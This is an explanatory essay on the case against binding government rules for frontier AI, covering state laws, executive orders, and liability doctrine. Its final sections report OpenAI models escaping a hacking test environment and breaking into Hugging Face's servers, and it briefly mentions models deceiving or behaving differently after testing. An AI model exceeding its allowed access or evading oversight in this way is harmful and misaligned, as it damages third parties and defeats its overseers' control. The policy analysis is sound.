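# The case against mandatory government rules on frontier AI, and the countries that make it

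## What counts as a binding rule on frontier AI, and what its opponents reject

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do that work. Governments disagree about whether the law should bind these companies while they build and release their models. The European Union, China and a few American states have decided that it should, to differing degrees. The US federal government has mostly relied on promises from the companies, and many firms, trade associations, scholars and other governments also think binding rules are a mistake.

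Opponents of binding rules on frontier AI do not all reject the same thing. A trade association that fights a state law may be lobbying for a federal one, and a government that refuses to join a treaty may have strict rules at home. Some critics would accept a duty to compensate victims but not a duty to ask permission, while others want no new law at all. An argument for one of these positions often does not support the others.

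### From training to release

A developer is a company that trains a frontier model, not one that only uses it. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) until it predicts a huge body of text and other data well. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

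American states define a frontier model by how much computation was used to train it. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can estimate that number before training starts. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Hacking ability is closer than computation to what the government fears, but Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out that developers may know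 little about where the threshold lies.

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff and outside specialists measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology, then attack its safeguards to see whether they hold. Before launching its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams spend thousands of hours in total on such attacks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). During testing, the company may already be using the model internally to write code or run experiments. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this period, so California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

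Developers often release a model in steps, first to a few trusted partners and then to paying customers who use it through the developer's servers. Some go further and publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A regulator's order to withdraw a model can work if it runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off within hours, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

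A legislature can therefore intervene at several points. It can require a licence or notification before training, and tests or outside audits while the developer prepares the model. Before release, it can require publication, a waiting period or official approval. After release, it can demand incident reports, order a withdrawal or make the developer pay for damage.

### Rules, promises and liability

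A binding rule is a legal duty that the state can enforce with a penalty, an order or a ban. A company or state can make a voluntary commitment in the same words, but no court or agency can enforce it as law.

A preventive rule is one that a developer must meet before or during training or release, whether or not harm has occurred. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Drivers, for example, are subject to both. They need a licence and must keep to the speed limit even if they never hit anyone, and they owe damages if they do. Liability is also law, and the prospect of a large judgment can make a company careful in advance. But it lets the company decide how careful to be, and it works only if a victim can prove what caused the harm and the defendant can pay.

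Rules also differ in whom they bind. Rules on development bind the company that trains a model, while rules on use bind whoever deploys it, such as a bank that uses it to screen loan applicants. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described California's act as novel because it puts duties on the developers of models, whereas other bills had targeted the businesses that deploy them. Illinois now has both kinds of rule, since it separately regulates the use of AI in hiring. Many self-described opponents of AI regulation do not object to the hiring law.

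The main binding rules that reach frontier developers are these:

- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
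- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties but a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party from 2028, an obligation without parallel in the other two states according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
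- China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that can sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

None of the five requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model. China's comes closest to requiring permission to release one. The American laws mostly require companies to write plans, disclose them and keep to them, though the debate often proceeds as if licensing were being proposed. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Congress was still reworking its leading bill at the start of December 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

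### Five positions that share a name

The most sweeping view is that AI needs no laws of its own. The investor Marc Andreessen defended it in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that hacking, theft and building a bioweapon are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, so the state should prosecute those crimes and let companies build AI as fast as they can. Even he added that the law should ban any new bad use someone identified, and people who hold the view without exceptions are hard to find.

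Andreessen's concession is more or less the starting point for people who want new rules only where existing law has gaps. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology took this position in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. It judged that existing statutes could deal with many of the risks and that a separate AI law was unnecessary for now, and it proposed targeted amendments where a review found gaps. This approach depends on what counts as a gap. If no current law requires developers to test a model before release, supporters of regulation will see a gap in what opponents consider freedom.

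Meta objects to prevention in particular. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers and finds that Meta rejects the premise of pre-release review because it says the United States could lose its lead through even a month's delay. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Under Google's proposal, developers would certify their own compliance to an industry-funded, government-supervised body before releasing a significantly more capable model. That is a preventive duty, but Google presents it as certification rather than as a discretionary power for officials to block a release. Anthropic wants an agency to have that power.

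Some opponents accept national rules but oppose state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants federal preemption, meaning a US federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Its president, Matt Schruers, said at a December 2026 debate that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He wants one standard that a company can follow in all fifty states. He has also warned against an overly restrictive federal approach (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the CCIA has views on the content of the rules as well as on who writes them.

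The Trump administration wants a national standard for AI but rejects global governance, meaning international bodies or treaties with authority over how states or firms develop AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Six months later the White House asked Congress for a statute setting a "minimally burdensome national standard", though the emphasis was plainly on keeping the burden small.

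These positions answer different questions, so they can't be ranked from extreme to moderate. Meta's objection concerns what the law may require of a developer, while the CCIA's largely concerns which legislature may require it. Someone could support strict federal licensing and oppose all state laws. Similarly, the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules is a reason to have a single set, but not a reason to have none.

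### Three hard cases

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" has been the administration's official name for AI since that month). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it carries no penalty. The companies agree to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. On paper, the accord includes an outside check that California's act does not require.

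The accord is still a voluntary commitment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, no agency could fine it under the accord. The signatories seem to agree that the accord is not binding, since their text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company could face a claim under ordinary consumer-protection law for falsely telling its customers it had passed an audit, but not for openly giving up on audits.

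A law that requires developers to publish a safety plan but leaves the contents to them is a binding rule, because the state can punish a developer that publishes nothing. If the plan is due before release, the law is also a preventive rule, even though no official has to read or approve the plan.

California's version is stronger than that. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes commitments that the company drafted for itself enforceable. A developer may still weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Smaller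 companies that train a model above the threshold must also publish certain information and report incidents, but the act's civil penalty clause names only large developers, which leaves the smaller companies' duties close to voluntary commitments.

Opponents object even to laws that mainly require disclosure. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill requiring public safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state senate. The letter is imperfect evidence of opposition to publication duties, though, because the administration objects to state AI laws more generally and might have accepted the same text from Congress.

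**A government with no AI law can still block a model.** Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. An opponent of preventive rules could accept all of these terms. But the disclaimer only limits what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

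Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, the government used one of those powers and sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not readily verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Slaughter and May, more than 100 approved US organisations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

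The directive was binding, since a legal order took two products off the market. It is harder to call it a rule, because it addressed one company and two models already on sale, and it applied no published standard that another developer could have consulted. A government can therefore have the power to stop a frontier model without having passed any frontier AI law, so the absence of a law doesn't show that it leaves developers alone. The episode also makes the 30-day scheme look less voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already called the order "voluntary in form" while pointing to the considerable machinery behind it, and a developer deciding whether to cooperate now knows that the same government can force a model off the market by letter.

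Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the weakness officials appeared to have in mind exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company objected to the procedure and the standard of proof, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

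## The argument that it is too early to know what to regulate

Anthropic complained in June 2026 that officials had taken its models off the market without demonstrating the danger. Many opponents of frontier AI laws think legislatures would make the same mistake on a larger scale, because nobody yet knows enough about the technology to write a sensible rule. Their argument goes like this:

1. Frontier AI changes so quickly that a rule written around today's models will soon describe models nobody uses.
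2. Regulators cannot yet tell which of the predicted dangers are real.
3. Rules written now will therefore target the wrong things, and governments find it hard to repeal a rule once it is in force.
4. So the state should wait until it observes a harm, and then make a rule against that harm.

This argument is about timing, so anyone who makes it sincerely should be ready to say what evidence would justify a rule, and should support one when that evidence arrives. It also depends on the unstated assumption that the first serious harm will be small enough to recover from.

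### Huang's "actual harm" principle

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading supplier of the chips that train and run AI models. On 2 September 2026 he spoke to reporters at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to Business Standard, his advice was to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", because the technology is still "in its formative stages". He wanted companies rather than officials to take responsibility for making products safe.

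Huang also told the meeting that the worst outcome for a country would be getting left behind, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on 'theoretical' harms*. He treats uncertainty as a reason to delay rules but not adoption. That is consistent only if a mistaken rule does more damage than a mistaken deployment. Light rules also help Nvidia's sales, though that doesn't make him wrong.

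He explained the principle in more detail two weeks later, at an AI event that King Charles held in Scotland. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said authorities should watch for cases where a deployment "goes wrong" and add to existing law when needed. He also said developers should test products strictly in sealed laboratories before release, and compared this to testing a car or an aircraft engine.

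The engine is an awkward example for him, because under American law an airline may not fly with an engine type that the Federal Aviation Administration has not certified. A defender can reply that aviation regulators have learned what to test for from a century of failures, while nobody has an equivalent list of tests for a model that people use for everything from homework to hacking. Congress did not provide for federal certification of aircraft until 1926, more than twenty years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But the risk of waiting was small, because an early aeroplane could kill only the few people on board or on the ground beneath it.

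How much Huang's principle forbids depends on what counts as actual harm. If someone must already have suffered an injury or a loss, a near miss doesn't count, and neither does a laboratory test in which a model breaks into a system its testers told it to leave alone. If near misses and test results do count, the principle permits quite a lot of regulation. The 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which The Indian Express attributes to a rogue OpenAI agent, was an actual harm on either reading. But Huang also wants evidence that existing law has failed. Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* describes a September interview with CBS in which Huang said governments should add no new regulation until a gap is clear.

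Huang himself sometimes favors acting on a danger before it has hurt anyone. He thinks AI labs that cannot control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). Dina (2026) also reports, in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, that he puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. If nobody can yet tell which dangers are real, it is too early to put that risk at zero.

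### Permission, precaution and Collingridge's dilemma

Huang's advice resembles an older position in technology policy. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long defended "permissionless innovation". R Street's *Weekend Interview* defines this as the idea that society does best when innovators don't need prior approval. Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

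Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the state should restrict an activity that might do serious damage until its promoters show that it is safe. A weaker form, which governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Thierer's principle reverses the strong form's burden of proof. Experiments go ahead unless someone can identify what the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* calls a "concrete, near-term threat", and targeted laws deal with specific abuses.

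The R Street Institute says policymakers must choose between these two defaults. California's SB 53 doesn't fit either well, since it imposes duties on developers but doesn't require them to ask permission. Thierer's contrast is therefore a stronger argument against licensing than against the American state laws that opponents are actually fighting.

In April 2025, Thierer proposed a pause in AI rulemaking to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He had earlier recommended restraint with Castillo and Russell in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, because AI was at a "nascent stage". Huang was still calling the technology formative in September 2026. Anyone who argues that AI is too immature to regulate needs some test for when the early stage has ended, because a field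 that keeps changing can always look immature.

Some people who are not libertarians also doubt that anyone can predict how new technologies will develop. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, conclude that AI will be unusually difficult to regulate effectively, compared with earlier technologies. They point to solar power forecasts, which for more than a decade predicted that growth would level off or decline while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. The example supports the premise that experts misjudge new technologies, but the forecasts were too low, so a government that relied on them would have prepared too late.

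The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course fairly easily but doesn't know enough about the consequences to justify doing so. Later the consequences are clear, but by then businesses, habits and infrastructure depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

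Opponents of early rules tend to emphasize how little is known about a technology at first, while supporters emphasize how hard it is to control later. Collingridge thought both problems were real. He favored decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. This principle applies to laws as well as technologies, so it counts against both a licensing agency that nobody can abolish and the release of open weights that nobody can recall.

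### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case for regulatory restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, no measurement taken today will settle whether the war will happen. They put catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI system that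 pursues goals nobody intended, in the same category as the asteroid.

If they are right, research is very valuable and a restriction adopted before the results are in may be a waste. But the comparison makes waiting look a little better than it is, because observing an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas developers learn about dangerous models partly by building more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a system's capacity to absorb harm and keep working, to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement. A country that relied on such limits would have little other protection if someone leaked a model's weights. They also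 warn that early laws set categories that are hard to change later. A law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, for example, covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI's capabilities emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify the government in keeping some products off the market. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls an intervention extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They say precaution can still be warranted, but it needs a stronger justification.

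People who make this argument cite encryption as their main precedent. The US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed mandatory government access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode is good evidence that officials can misjudge a technology early on, but the courts and the executive eventually removed the restrictions, so it does little to show that such mistakes last.

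Both essays support transparency requirements, so neither is a case against all binding rules. In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. A legislator can fairly cite them against a licensing bill, but not against a disclosure bill.

### How likely would the disaster have to be?

A simple calculation shows what someone must believe in order to favour waiting. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose a rule costs 10 billion dollars a year, including the cost of its mistakes, and reduces by 30 per cent the chance of a disaster that would cost 5 trillion dollars. The rule pays for itself when the yearly chance of the disaster, without the rule, is above

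10 / (0.3 × 5,000) = 0.67 per cent,

or about one in 150. If the rule reduced the chance by only 3 per cent, the threshold would be ten times higher, at about 6.7 per cent. So the effectiveness of the rule matters as much as the size of the danger.

This leaves out the possibility of learning. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real. If it is, the disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and if it isn't, the chance is zero, so the average yearly chance is 1 per cent. Suppose too that a year of research will settle the question, and that the government will want the rule afterwards only if the danger is real. It can adopt the rule now or wait for the answer.

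During that year, the rule costs 10 billion dollars and prevents an expected 15 billion in losses (0.3 × 1 per cent × 5 trillion). If the government can repeal the rule as soon as the danger proves false, it should act now. But if the rule would stay in force for nine more years regardless, waiting is much better, because there is a one-in-two chance of wasting another 90 billion, which adds 45 billion to the expected cost.

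Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. If nobody could repair the damage and losses over the following decades totaled 20 trillion dollars, the expected saving during the first year would be 60 billion dollars, which is enough to justify even the rule that nobody can repeal.

| Loss from the disaster | How long a mistaken rule lasts | Expected saving in the first year | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
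|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 1 year | $15 billion | $10 billion | Act now |
| $5 trillion | 10 years | $15 billion | $55 billion | Wait |
| $20 trillion | 10 years | $60 billion | $55 billion | Act now |
| $5 trillion | 2 years | $15 billion | $15 billion | Even |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning for AI. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor still count a 2024 piece on the unreliability of these probabilities as foundational. They add that the other inputs to the calculation are uncertain even in direction. If licensing made society more brittle, it could raise the chance of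 disaster, and then no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify it.

They are right that the calculation can't tell a government what to do. But a government that waits is also betting that the danger is small or that the rule would fail, even if it never writes down the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be correct. They also argue on principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That objection would stand even if the calculation favoured the rule, although a large enough danger to third parties would make it harder to defend.

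### Harm that comes too late

Waiting for observed harm works well when each incident does limited damage. A faulty car injures some people, investigators find the defect, and the regulator orders a recall. Waiting fails if the first clear evidence is a disaster. Mint's *Will NVIDIA supply chips to develop unsafe AI?* reports that Sunil Mittal, who runs the Indian telecoms company Bharti Airtel, asked whether governments would "wake up only when an accident happens". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was on the same G20 programme as Huang and agreed with him that countries must use AI, still told the ministers that "worry is how we anticipate problems", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*.

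Opponents reply that small failures will come before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably on minor ones. An organisation would not give more responsibility to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. The argument is plausible for clumsy systems but less so for one that behaves well during testing and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem.

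The reply is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Hacking is common and victims can usually recover, so governments can learn from it as they go. They might not get that chance with an engineered pandemic. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

Resilience, however, needs government funding. The 2026 essay calls the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blames a policymaking process that makes ordinary legislation hard to pass. It also acknowledges that intervention might have reduced the damage from the early internet's worms and viruses. A government that rejects restrictions and also neglects its defences is following only the convenient part of the essay's advice.

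### Rules that produce the missing knowledge

People who want to wait because too little is known should welcome rules that produce information. Under the reporting duties in California and New York, officials learn of failures they might otherwise never hear about. Narayanan and Kapoor count reporting requirements and whistleblower protection among their "no regret" policies, which help no matter what AI turns out to be. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports and so contains mainly what journalists found worth covering. During a learning period without any reporting duty, officials would likewise hear mainly about failures that journalists chose to cover.

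Opponents can answer that a legislature has to define an incident before requiring reports, and may define it badly. They can also say that companies already share what they know, for instance under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. The first point is fair, but a bad definition in a reporting law mostly produces useless reports, whereas in a licensing law it keeps a useful product off the market. Voluntary sharing works least well when a company has something embarrassing to hide.

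Compulsory testing is a harder case. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests. A duty to run tests and publish the results would produce knowledge, much as incident reporting would. But if a failed test can block a release, officials have to decide what counts as failing, which opponents say nobody can do yet. The argument from ignorance therefore has real force against letting officials block releases but little against disclosure, so the White House needs some other justification for opposing Utah's disclosure bill.

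### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which addresses the fear that bad rules will last forever. In the calculation above, waiting was clearly better than regulating now, but adding a two-year limit made the two options equal.

Opponents have reason to doubt that legislatures will let laws expire. Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Officials who use a power will lobby to keep it, and so may companies that have paid to comply and want their competitors to do the same. Still, an expiry date forces a vote that opponents can win, which is better for them than needing a majority for repeal.

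Expiry dates also make planning harder. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) finds mixed evidence that technology regulation itself harms innovation, and more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. This counts against waiting to regulate as much as it counts against short-lived laws, because a company that expects a law but doesn't know when it will come or what form it will take also faces uncertainty.

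Officials can still act on AI while Congress waits to legislate. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite the export controls on Anthropic's models and the reported White House pressure on OpenAI to limit a release as examples of what officials do without a suitable statute. They call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with hasty software fixes that make more work for programmers later. Thierer could reasonably say that he also opposes improvised orders and that officials should simply enforce existing laws, but that works only if those laws already cover most of what frontier AI is likely to do.

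## The argument that existing law is enough

Many opponents of new rules share Thierer's confidence in existing law. They argue that AI harms people when somebody uses it to do things like read a scan, approve a loan, steer a car or rob a bank. Regulators, statutes and courts already cover each of these uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has years of experience with software that reads scans, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn medicine, finance and transport before it could do the job as well. Companies would also have to answer to two authorities for the same product.

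Michael Kratsios made this argument to G20 ministers in September 2026, when he said governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". The Indian Express reports that he would still allow rules for "novel" situations, as do the Carolina Principles he was promoting at the meeting. Few people think every new technology needs its own rules, so the dispute is over whether frontier AI does. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) doubts that existing agencies are equipped for autonomous systems.

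The argument also depends on harm coming from the use of a model. If a model can hurt someone while its developer is still testing it, there may be no doctor, bank or driver for a sector regulator to supervise.

### What a claimant has to prove

American product liability law lets a person sue the maker of a defective product. If the defect arose in manufacturing, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million, the maker is liable even if it was careful. But complaints about AI mostly concern design or warnings, where the law is less favourable to claimants. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" liability for these defects has moved towards negligence, so the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that a court will weigh the alleged defect against how a fix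 would affect the product.

Courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product for those claims. Twelve cases against OpenAI, which a California court coordinated in February 2026, also rely on traditional product liability theories, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm.

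A negligence claim doesn't require a product. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused damage of a kind it could have foreseen. One common test of carelessness compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions this test but notes that scholars dispute it. Suppose a properly isolated test network would cost $1 million and remove a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million accident. P × L is then $5 million, which is more than B, so a company that does without the network is careless under this test.

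Foreseeability is the difficulty, because developers will argue that nobody could have predicted what an autonomous agent did. They may also blame a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only against sophisticated tricks, since otherwise a developer could benefit from weak safeguards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars a related defence. Under Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault.

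Consumer-protection law gives state attorneys general a simpler case. They generally have to prove an unfair or deceptive business practice, but they don't need an injured customer willing to sue. Eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These laws work best against a company that has broken its safety promises. Deception is harder to prove against a company that promises very little, though its conduct may still be unfair.

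The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), creates both criminal offences and a right to sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says that a civil claimant in a recent case had to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

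That case was Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its customers. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. The ruling fits the argument against new rules because it puts responsibility on the person who instructs the agent. But the decision concerned a preliminary injunction, and FindLaw reports that Amazon has asked the full court to rehear it.

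### An agent that escapes from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The incident is a good test of the existing-law argument because it involved no customer and one of the models was unreleased.

The Perplexity ruling doesn't help OpenAI much, because OpenAI ran the models itself and there was no user to whom a court could attribute the access. The judges also left open whether a company is liable when its agent has more autonomy or when its own servers contact the victim's directly. They held that "access" requires a person, and OpenAI is the obvious candidate here.

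It is unclear whether anyone could prove intent. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI told the models to hack, but nobody told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a prosecutor could still have a plausible case under a CFAA provision on reckless damage, because OpenAI disabled safeguards on a capable model that had a link, though restricted, to the outside world.

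Their theory has a gap, because the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness about the access isn't enough. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that deliberately running the test amounts to deliberately entering Hugging Face's computers.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped the lab. Robert Morris, who was convicted, wrote his worm to enter other people's computers but misjudged the damage it would do. OpenAI says it wanted its models to stay in the lab. That difference could decide a criminal case, but Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has yet said how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The law firm Mishcon de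 Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be an offence.

Hugging Face could have trouble recovering its losses. Product liability fits badly, since OpenAI was testing the models and Hugging Face wasn't using them. Negligence fits better, because a company that tests models' hacking abilities with the filters off can foresee hacking. But American courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, to someone with no prior relationship to the defendant. Hugging Face would probably need to show damage to its property, or bring a CFAA claim and again have to prove intent.

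Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI at the end of September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group is using the state's unfair competition law to bring a claim based on its anti-hacking law, but that as far as the group knows, no AI has ever hacked it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, so the group may lose before a judge considers the hack. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

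A state can also sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a considerable number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

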